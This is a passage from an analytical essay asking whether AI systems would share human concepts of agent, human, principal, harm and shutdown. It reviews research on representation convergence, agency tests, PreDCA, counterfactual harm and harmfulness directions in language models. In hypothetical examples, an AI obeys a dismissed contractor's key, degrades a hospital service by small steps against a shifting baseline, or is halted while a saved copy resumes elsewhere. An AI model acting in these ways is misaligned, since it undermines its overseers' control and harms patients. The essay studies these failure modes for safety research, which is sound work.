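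After correction, more capable models still generally shared more links. You et al. then also required each shared link to have a similar length in both models. The table shows how much of the original overlap remained as they tightened this requirement. The second column, calculated from their formula, shows how much credit a shared link keeps if its length differs by 10% between the two models.

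| Tolerance | Credit for a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap left | Spanning-tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall was inevitable, since a stricter rule gives less credit for the same mismatch. More informatively, the scores also rose less steeply with capability as the rule tightened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

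The "globally" part of this claim is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The overlap between trees therefore mostly measures the same thing as the one-nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improved with model size.

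They argue more broadly that researchers reached different conclusions because they used tests of different strength. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse does not hold. For example, squaring every distance in one model would leave all its neighbours unchanged but could lower its CKA with another model. The MIT team's hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, the strongest of these tests, but their main evidence came from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

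The models order distances differently, rather than just measuring them on different scales. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for the best conversion from one model's distances to the other's. Allowing any conversion that preserved order, instead of only a straight-line one, typically explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the mismatch.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why different models might agree on an object's nearest neighbours but not on the distances between objects. They propose that a model represents an object by adding together directions for a few of its attributes, so a fire engine might be "red" plus "vehicle" plus "emergency". Objects that share most of their attributes therefore end up close together in any good model. But each model weights the attributes differently, so the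 distances between less similar objects vary from model to model. When the researchers broke representations down into such attributes, the results often matched better across models than the original representations did.

### What the scores can show about safety concepts

These results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the word "collapse" suggests. A natural latent between a caption and a photograph could contain only what each reveals by itself, which is usually the kind of thing in the picture and little about its pose or lighting. Wentworth never expected the two to lead to the same representation of every detail. Broad agreement on categories is roughly what the hypothesis would predict, but models that learned from the same human records would show it too.

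The disagreement between vision and language models may also matter less for safety than it seems. For the AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster, the question is whether its later concepts match its earlier ones, and both versions would receive much the same kinds of data. Models of the same kind agree far more than models of different kinds. In the ImageNet comparison, six language models from several families ranked the distances within a class in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is some of the best evidence for convergence, but it comes from descriptions of ordinary photographs.

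All these scores are averages over their test sets, so they can hide a complete mismatch on the few cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of the 1,024 images involve harm or a machine being shut down, and two models share half their neighbours on all the other images but none on those ten. Their overlap would be 0.495, compared with 0.5 if the ten had been like the rest.

Models probably agree less on unusual concepts. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found that their representations overlapped more for more frequent words. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that appears a hundredth as often would have ten times the noise. "Harm" and "off" are common words, but few texts discuss whether an AI's saved copy counts as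 off.

A photograph may also leave out what determines whether an act is harmful. A picture of one person injecting another looks the same whether or not the patient agreed, so a vision model could place it correctly among other medical scenes without representing anything about consent. Shutdown happens to a system over time, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* points out that researchers have hardly begun to test the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions.

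Two models with a perfect overlap score could still classify things differently, because the score depends on which things are close together, not on where each model sets the boundary of a concept. For example, both could place a machine on standby between a running one and an unplugged one, with all the same neighbours, but only one model might count it as off.

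## Agents, humans and principals as candidates

Similarity scores can't show where a model puts the boundary of a concept, so they can't settle whether AI systems would share any particular concept. Several researchers have tried to define the boundary of "agent" exactly. Biology mostly determines what counts as "human". "Principal" is the hardest of the three, because whether an AI should take instructions from someone depends on much more than what that person is like.

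### Goals as a shorthand for behaviour

If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck, because they will see it coming and won't want to be hit. Nobody could predict this by tracing light from the brick to the eye and nerve signals from the eye to the legs. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from cases like this that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, about as real as centres of gravity.

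He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anybody has found that description. For example, sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, you can send "ten black, ten white, and so on" plus a list of the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits.

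Treating something as an agent can save much more than this. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer built from about 10 trillion cells in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. To predict the computer's next move, you could calculate the state of every cell through a few hundred thousand steps, or work out its best move. You can do the second in your head, though it can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the machine.

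This is a strong argument that "agent" is a useful concept, but it doesn't show that every mind would use it. Dennett also describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for frequent errors. Brown finds more structure in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does much more work. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks both patterns are real. The AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster might, like Brown, predict its technicians from finer patterns than their goals. Dennett's example fits the "useful" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the "unique" one.

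### Two formal tests

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a "device", which reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, or an "agent", which tries to reach one of the balloons but may make mistakes. The observer works out how probable the triangle's moves are under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the triangle is an agent.

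The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to the moves. A lower value is a better fit, and each extra unit means the moves are about 2.7 times less probable under that description.

| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
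| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An observer who starts with even odds would end up at odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle going straight to its balloon is an agent. Even the slow route to the blue balloon looks like an agent's, because a simple device would hardly ever get there.

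The result depends on what the observer thinks agents can do. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. Its moves score 64.5 as a device, 30.3 as an agent that can change its goal, and 92.1 as an agent that can't, where a lower score means a better fit. Two observers could therefore watch the same moves and be almost certain of opposite answers. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they set out to measure a subjective probability. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that they tried the method only in small gridworlds.

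The concept of an agent also becomes less useful as computing power becomes more plentiful. If we ignore running time, the possible device descriptions include "run a planner with this goal", so describing something as an agent can shorten the description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing device descriptions for the time they take to run.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. In a wider pipe, it would sit there while the water flowed past. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

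Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. It would also adjust if the ice made it slip most of the time. But if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop caring about the ice. The experiment therefore shows that the mouse is an agent, and also that it wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a means of getting it.

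To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. A person in the same room, once told about the rewiring, would leave the heater off on a cold day. If you then disconnect the switch from the heater, news about the heater no longer gives the person any reason to use the switch differently, which shows that they had changed how they used it for the sake of its effect on the heater.

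The two tests agree about stones and people but disagree about some systems in between. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because its goal, "keep the room near this temperature", is about as simple to state as its mechanism, "if it is too cold, start heating". They also think there is a strong case for describing the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an agent even without any search, because its goal of winning is much easier to state than its long list of weights. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is the training process. A network that has finished training is generally not an agent by itself, because it won't adapt when the effects of its moves change.

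The same ambiguity arises in the hospitals' cluster. A backup script will keep sending the same commands even if their effects change, so the script alone is not an agent, but the script and its author together are. Unlike most frozen networks, a language model may adapt if told that a command now does something else. Two systems could understand all of this fully and still disagree about which things count as agents.

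The test also requires the right experiments. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but only if the agents choose optimally and can learn about each change the experimenter makes. People often don't choose optimally and can't learn about every change.

Nobody has yet derived agency from a system's physical workings in a way that fits all the examples. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by swimming on while the concentration rises and tumbling in a random direction when it falls. Biologists understand this as gathering information and pursuing a goal, but their detailed models contain only chemical reactions, and they have no method for deriving the goal from those reactions. Financial markets are also hard to fit into a theory of agency. Even an ideal market that nobody can exploit need not behave as though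 it had one consistent set of preferences, because the prices it will accept can depend on the order of earlier trades.

"Agent" is therefore a good candidate for a natural abstraction in clear cases such as people, because any system with limited computing power that has to predict people would gain a great deal from the concept. It is a poor candidate in borderline cases, since there is little reason to expect such a system to apply the concept to thermostats, scripts, companies and other AI systems the way we do.

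### Humans as a kind

"Human" has a clearer boundary. Someone who walks into the server room appears on the camera, opens the door with a badge, makes a noise and warms the air. Any one of these signals is usually enough to show that a person is there, so the person's presence is approximately redundant. Presence alone doesn't mediate between the signals, because the camera and microphone signals also both depend on who the person is and whether they are in a hurry. But because presence is redundant, any model that fully explains how the signals are correlated will contain the information that somebody is in the room.

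The human species is a natural abstraction in much the same way as tulips and sunflowers are. You can infer a lot about the rest of a person's body from a voice, a footprint or a drop of blood, and this works for billions of people. No living population is halfway between humans and chimpanzees, so a learner that sorted animals by almost any combination of features would find the same gap. The gap is partly luck, because relatives that might have blurred it, such as the Neanderthals, died out.

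People disagree about whether some cases count as human, such as embryos, patients whose brains have stopped working, and a possible future simulation of someone's brain. An AI can't share our concept in these cases because we don't have a single one. Such cases are rare today, but an AI that searched hard for easy ways to satisfy a goal about humans might create many more of them.

The bigger practical difficulty is that many AI systems encounter people mainly through text. A fluent message used to be strong evidence of a human author, but other AI systems now write fluently too. If AI systems write half of the messages that read like a person's, then reading one leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether a person wrote it, as much as before the AI read anything. The cluster's AI would still have cameras and badge readers, but a system that saw only messages would need other evidence.

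There is some direct evidence that language models form a category for people without being given labels. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) studied ELMo and BERT, two early models that learned by predicting missing or neighbouring words. They trained a small classifier on each model's representations to decide whether a phrase was the name of something or a similar specific item, such as a date. The classifier also sorted the positive cases into up to 32 groups of its own, without being told which names belonged to people. They then compared these groups with human labels, using an F1 score that reaches 1 when a group contains all the right items and nothing else.

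| Category | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Event | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Law | 0.01 | 0.02 |

ELMo's representations had a clear group for people, while BERT's tended to group people with countries, cities and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. BERT's representations contained more information about the categories than these groups show, though not in as simple a form as the labels. When a similar classifier received the correct labels during training, its average score across all types was 0.87, compared with about 0.5 without them.

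This is good evidence that a person category *can* emerge without labels, because the method leaves little room for a classifier to construct one that isn't prominent in the model. It is weaker evidence of convergence, since two models of English grouped people differently. The category is also narrower than "human" because it covers names in sentences, and those names can belong to fictional characters. Both models learned from human writing, so the result doesn't distinguish between Wentworth's view and the view that models get their concepts from us.

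ELMo and BERT are also far smaller than the models of 2026, which have to keep track of who is speaking and what that speaker wants and already knows. If Marks, Lindsey and Olah are right that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, recent models must represent much more about people than which words are names. That would give them a richer concept of a person, though not necessarily of a living human body, because a model can simulate a robot or a ghost just as well.

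"Human" is the best candidate for a natural abstraction among the three concepts. Any system that observes people through several senses should form it, and should agree with us that nearly everyone alive today is human. A system that receives only text may instead form the concept "someone who writes like a person". The two concepts used to cover almost the same cases, but AI systems now write like people too.

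### Principals as a role

A kind, such as "human" or "tree", groups things by what they are like, while a role, such as "goalkeeper", "tenant" or "principal", groups them by how they relate to other things. Someone can take on or lose a role without changing in any other way. Suppose the night-shift technician's authority over the cluster ends at 7:00 a.m. At 7:01 she looks and sounds the same, and she may type the same commands, but the AI should no longer follow them.

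Who counts as a principal also depends on which AI is involved. Suppose the hospitals own one AI and lease another from a company that maintains their scanners. Both AIs could know exactly who works for whom and agree about which staff are human, yet still be right to take instructions from different people. The general relation "this system answers to that person" may well be a natural abstraction, because knowing it helps an observer predict what an organisation will do. But an AI could understand this relation without knowing which system it is or who has authority over it. "Whoever I answer to" is therefore a reflective concept in a mild sense, since who it refers to depends partly on facts about the AI itself.

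A more dangerous disagreement is about what gives someone authority. Suppose one AI at a hospital has learned to treat anyone with a valid signing key as a principal, while another uses the staff roster. Throughout training, the same people have keys and appear on the roster. Then the hospital dismisses a contractor at noon, but the contractor's key works until midnight. Both AIs know the contractor is human, but the first keeps obeying the contractor until the key expires, while the second stops at once.

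In a well-run hospital, the roster, the keys and the employment contracts nearly always agree, so information about who is in charge is approximately redundant across them. An AI could learn a good concept of its principals from any of these records. But the records agree because people maintain them, and an intruder who edits the roster and issues new keys can make them all name the wrong person. If two boards both claim to run the hospital, the records may conflict. Which board has the authority depends on laws, contracts and sometimes a court that hasn't ruled yet, so no further fact about the physical world will settle the question.

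### PreDCA, an attempt to define the principal

Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), a way for an AI to find the person it should serve without a list of names. It replaces "whoever I answer to" with a causal question that an outside observer could answer.

The AI first has to work out which programs are running in the world, including those that human brains run. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines a mathematical operation for this, called the "bridge transform". Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would be different had its output been different. The definition lets different hypotheses describe the physical world differently, so it should still apply after an ontological shift.

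The AI then works out which of those programs are agents, and what they want. For a program G and a possible goal U, Kosoy measures

g = −log₂ (probability that a random strategy achieves U at least as well as G does)

and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe U. If only one random strategy in a million does as well as G, then g is about 20 bits. If the goal takes 12 bits to describe, the final score is 8. The subtraction excludes silly cases, such as a table that is extremely good at being exactly that table, because a goal that specific takes a very long description.

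Next, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The engineer who could have cancelled the project is a precursor, but so are the engineer's grandparents. Kosoy therefore suggests choosing the nearest one, roughly the agent in the quickest two-way contact with the AI. The AI infers what that agent wanted and helps bring it about. Because precursors come before the AI, it can't make its job easier by changing what its user wants or creating a new user who is easier to please.

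The main objection is that PreDCA might not exclude impostors. The AI has to consider an enormous number of hypotheses about its universe, and in some of them it is running inside a simulation built by another being to win its loyalty. That being would count as a precursor. Kosoy would use a classifier, based partly on a rough model of the human brain, to discard any hypothesis that contains precursors who are clearly not humans, animals or known AI systems. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a rough model won't be enough, because such a large search can turn up impostors that closely resemble humans. The classifier also can't look for human bodies, since recognising a body under any possible physics would require a solution to the ontology identification problem. The AI would still have to search a huge space and throw out the dangerous results, which is the difficulty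 PreDCA was meant to remove.

As a possible answer, Kosoy conjectured, but did not prove, that an AI and its user must arrive at compatible beliefs if they live in the same world and each can see what the other sees. The user should then accept any hypothesis the AI ended up with, which would rule out an impostor. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renamed the proposal "Physicalist Superimitation", still described it as hypothetical, and said that most of the work on the wider theory lay ahead.

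A more ordinary problem is that PreDCA identifies whoever was there at the start, but authority can later pass to other people. If another company buys the hospitals, its managers may become the cluster's rightful principals though they had no part in creating it. The original user might want the AI to accept the new managers, but the AI would have to infer that wish correctly. Kosoy also lists as a weakness that an AI confident about what its user wants will defer to the user only as far as those wants require. The user PreDCA defines is therefore someone whose values the AI should serve, but not necessarily someone who can tell it to stop.

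A safety goal needs a concept of "principal" that picks out who *ought* to be able to give the AI instructions, and this concept is a weak candidate for a natural abstraction. An AI could learn from observation that people and machines answer to others, and would probably find this useful, but it couldn't work out who ought to instruct it from the structure of the world alone. People would have to tell it, keep the answer up to date, and prevent intruders from changing it.

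## Harm as a candidate

People usually decide whether something harmed a person by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist is worse off than if the driver had stopped. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it.

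Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Suppose an agent acts and the outcome is y. Let y* be an outcome that might have followed if the agent had taken some default action instead, and let U measure how well off the person is. The harm is

Σ P(y* | what happened) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

added up over every possible y*. The maximum ensures that only the alternatives in which the person would have done better count.

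The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%. The table shows what happens to 100 typical patients, assuming, as the paper does, that the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't.

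| Outcome | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Treatment 2 also saves more people who would have died without treatment, so its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for Treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. An AI that chose only by recovery rate would rank the two equally, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

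A clinical trial would not reveal the difference, since it would show only that 80% of patients recover with either treatment and 50% recover without treatment. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if the allergy affected only patients who were going to die anyway, but it would harm 20 in 100 if the allergy affected only patients who were going to recover. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so an AI could predict them perfectly and still not know how much harm Treatment 2 does.

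This makes harm a poor fit for the theorems on natural latents. A natural latent has to be recoverable from each of two observations, but when a patient dies after treatment, there may be no evidence of what would have happened without it. Sometimes there is, such as a blood test that shows whether the patient could fight off the disease.

Richens and colleagues also consider an AI whose training score depends only on the circumstances, its action and the outcome. They prove that, under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the highest-scoring action needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would serve the person at least as well on average and do less harm. Retraining in the new conditions with the same scoring rule doesn't help. For example, trainers could subtract extra points for deaths after Treatment 2. If a new strain of the disease made Treatment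 1 the one that killed people who would have recovered, the penalty would push the AI towards Treatment 1. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common, but it shows that a record of good outcomes can't fully replace a concept of harm.

### What the comparison leaves open

The formula also needs a default action, so even a perfect model of what would have happened doesn't settle whether someone was harmed. Suppose a patient with this disease gets no treatment and dies. If a passing stranger could have treated them and didn't, the natural default is no treatment, so the stranger did no harm. If a doctor ignored guidelines that called for Treatment 1, the natural default is Treatment 1, which would have saved the patient with probability 0.6. The doctor's harm is therefore 0.6, even though the doctor and the stranger did the same thing with the same result. Richens and colleagues don't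 offer a general rule for choosing the default, and they think no single default suits every situation.

The formula also needs a measure of wellbeing. The example assumes that patients care only about survival, but some people in great pain would rather die sooner. A system that predicted exactly how long each patient would live, and in how much pain, would still need a way to weigh one against the other.

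The concept of harm is quite usable once someone supplies a default and a measure. Richens and colleagues applied it to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using no treatment as the default and symptom reduction as the measure. A dose slightly below the most effective one was only 2% less effective on average but did 90% less harm.

The AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster would face the same choice. Suppose test results usually take four hours, would take ten without the cluster, and could take two with the best schedule. One day the AI gives priority to another hospital, and the results take six hours. The patients wait two hours longer than on a normal day, four hours less than they would without the cluster, and four hours longer than they would with the best schedule. The AI could correctly predict when every result would arrive without favouring any of these comparisons.

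An AI could still learn which comparison people have in mind. Whether people complain, sue or apologise depends partly on whether they think someone has been harmed, so learning their standards would help a system predict what they do. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would have no concept of harm at all, and it resembles Wentworth's point that a nonhuman mind might need the concept "easy for a human to understand". But the AI would be learning what particular people count as harm, which varies from person to person.

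The AI's own behaviour can also shift their standards. If the default is whatever patients got last week, an AI could make results five minutes slower every week without ever being more than five minutes worse than the default. After a year, results would take more than eight hours instead of four.

### A default level of wellbeing

The comparison with what would have happened also gives some odd answers. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack counts as harmless under the simple account. The account also implies that Batman harms Robin by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, because Robin would have been better off with them. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

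Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. An event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation can hold some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If that stays fixed, he lives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Robin suffers no harm if his default is having no clubs, but he does if he is Batman's long-serving caddy and gets a new set every season.

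Something still has to determine the default. Beckers and colleagues think a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), sets the American default at a 20% tip. They consider it an advantage that the default can vary, because people who disagree about harm can then say exactly what they disagree about. That seems right for a court, but it is less helpful for deciding whether different minds would share the concept of harm.

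Another of their examples shows that the answer can also depend on which options a model includes. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more seriously. If the only options were the fence and doing nothing, Beckers and colleagues say the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, and he is as good a driver as he believes, the car did strictly harm him.

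This is a small ontological shift that changes a verdict about harm. As the cluster's AI learns more, it will presumably find options that its operators never considered. Some of its past decisions would then count as strict harms under the new model, even though nothing more had happened to any patient.

Richens and colleagues object that the definition counts some harmless acts as harmful and some harmful acts as harmless. If someone else replaces the money a thief took, the victim ends up at the default level, so the theft counts as harmless. The definition also counts Treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived Treatment 2. By the paper's figures, this happens to 16 patients in 100, but the same number die after Treatment 2 and would have survived Treatment 1. Comparing each patient with their best alternative removes the difference between the treatments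 that the example was meant to show.

### Whether harm is one thing

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that no account of harm works. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved ones. He had proposed seven requirements for a theory of harm, five of which Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, considers unobjectionable. One of those five is that the theory should fit the cases, which existing theories fail to do. The two leading accounts are the counterfactual one and the view that to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* considers both probably false.

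Others find fewer problems with the ordinary concept of harm. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the counterfactual account against the claim that harm depends on context, and argues that moral theorists can keep classifying some acts as harmful without qualification. This is plausible for poisoning a healthy person, because the victim is worse off compared with any reasonable baseline.

If Bradley is right, an AI may have no single concept of harm to share with us, but it could still share concepts of particular harms, such as death, broken bones and burns. These are good candidates for natural abstractions. Each has many effects in different places, such as a person's movements, medical records and absence from work, and each can be identified without a baseline. A developer could list these injuries instead of relying on the word "harm", but the list would leave out some harms. As Richens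 and colleagues point out, a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has surely harmed them, even though the victim is still rich and uninjured.

### Harm as a crossed boundary

Some AI safety researchers hope to avoid the baseline by protecting boundaries. Andrew Critch argued in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the foundations of game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary. A later post by another author, *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, collects his definition and examples. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a network firewall and a national border. He considers boundaries more fundamental than preferences, and thinks the principles for respecting them are simple enough to carry over between species.

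Critch's formal version uses Markov blankets. Roughly, a system has a Markov blanket if its inside and outside are independent once you know the state of the boundary. This is the mediation condition again, with the boundary as the mediator. Boundaries therefore look much more like natural abstractions than wellbeing does. An observer can also often see a boundary violation, such as a bullet going through someone's skin, without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

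David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made boundaries part of a safety plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, has largely replaced. His hypothesis, which *Safety First* discusses at length, was that a limited set of conditions could make catastrophe unlikely without defining a good outcome, just as you can protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels without understanding music. He did not expect boundaries to capture everything people value, but he hoped they would still make sense in "alien and shifting predictive ontologies".

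The rule protects people from violence and pandemics, but Dalrymple accepted that it probably could not be used to prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. This limit is reasonable for a plan to prevent catastrophe, though it would be a serious gap if the rule were used in a hospital.

A commenter on the compilation raised two harder cases. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin and does nothing wrong. An AI might run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to support themselves, then stop and let them starve, all without crossing anyone's boundary. The compilation's author replied that a patient consents to surgery, and that breaking a promise to support people is a kind of theft. These replies are sensible, but they depend on consent and promises, which are much more like the concept of a principal than like a physical boundary such as skin.

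The same commenter cited a result that causal separations are everywhere in complex systems. This supports the view that boundaries are natural, but it also means an AI would find a huge number of them. An antibiotic, for example, can kill bacteria by damaging boundaries of the kind on Critch's list. Dalrymple's version of the goal protects "existing sentient beings", so the AI also needs to know which boundaries belong to such beings and which crossings matter. Boundaries are a better candidate for a natural abstraction than harm is, but only because they leave out some of what people mean by harm.

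### What language models represent

Researchers have looked for a concept of harm inside language models by comparing the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. They average the activity over many requests of each kind and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a score for harmfulness.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, did this for Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. They used 100 pairs of requests, each with a malicious version and a similar benign one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They compared the directions for different languages by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a middle layer, the cosine averaged 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90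 between English and an Indian language.

The same layer contains relatively little information about the language of a request. A simple classifier could identify the language 99.6% of the time near the input but only 40% of the time in this layer, compared with 17% for guessing. The model therefore seems to represent harmful requests in a form that is largely independent of wording. But this is only weak evidence that separately trained systems would agree, because one network processes all six languages and the requests are translations of one another. Kompella and Mahajan also found English words such as "harmful" in the model's internal activity while it worked in Indian languages, so the model may be applying a category it learned mainly in English to the other languages.

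Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. They derived a harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of text online and applied it to the rest. For most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless request more than 85% of the time. These included languages where the models often failed to refuse harmful requests, so a missing representation of harm can't explain many of those failures.

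However, harmful requests scored lower overall in languages with little text online, so a cut-off that worked in English could be wrong in Swahili. Requests mostly ranked in the same order across languages, but the score at which they began to count as harmful differed. One or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to improve the cut-off.

The agreement is weaker in some languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Only the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, and directions from English and Belarusian transferred to other languages much better than those from Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova also measured how well harmful and harmless requests separate, using a score that is near 0 when the two groups overlap and 1 when they are far apart.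 The score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues. Two groups can overlap in most respects and still differ along one direction, and a direction derived from well-covered languages may separate them even when one derived from Bashkir alone does not. Both studies suggest that the representation depends on how much text in a language the model was trained on, as we would expect if models learn their concepts from human records.

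### A concept of harm or a category of requests

All three studies may have found a concept of harm, or only a category of requests that developers label harmful. The labels come from collections of requests that people wrote to test safety training. Ivanova's harmful requests, for example, are translations from English benchmarks, and she notes that what a model ought to refuse varies with culture and law. A direction that separates these requests from ordinary ones might represent injury and loss, malicious intent, or just requests that a chatbot declines. Kompella and Mahajan used close pairs, which make it less likely that the direction represents only a difference in topic, but don't distinguish between the other possibilities.

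Cases outside the benchmarks could help distinguish the two readings. A direction for harm should respond more strongly to a rockfall that crushes a hiker's leg than to a request for the full text of a copyrighted novel, which many developers want refused although nobody gets hurt. A direction for forbidden requests should do the opposite, since nobody requested the rockfall. Researchers could also describe patients who die after Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 in nearly the same words, changing only what would have happened without treatment. If a model's harm score stayed the same, that direction would not capture the comparison central to the counterfactual account. Repeating the tests on models trained to predict text but not yet given any safety training would show how much of the category came from developers.

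The distinction matters a lot for the hospitals' cluster because hardly anybody would send its AI a malicious request. If the AI harmed patients, it would probably do so through ordinary decisions about which scans to process first, and a direction that detects forbidden requests would show nothing unusual.

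## Shutdown and the off-switch as candidates

Shutdown looks like an easier candidate than harm, because you can usually see that a machine has stopped without working out what would otherwise have happened. But people use the word for three things: the physical state of a stopped machine, an artefact made to stop a machine (the off-switch), and respecting shutdown. Respecting shutdown is a way of treating people, which includes stopping when they ask and leaving them able to ask. An AI could have an excellent concept of a stopped machine without having any concept of respecting shutdown.

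### Stopped machines, switches and compliance

As with the camera and the log, "off" is approximately redundant across the signs of a stopped server, such as silent fans, lower power use and unanswered messages, and it mediates fairly well between them. A system could hardly manage servers without this concept.

"Stopped for good" is a much poorer candidate. Suppose one in ten halted processes has a saved copy that will resume elsewhere overnight, and the console looks the same either way. Someone who knows the one-in-ten figure has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a halted process will run again, and reading the console doesn't reduce it.

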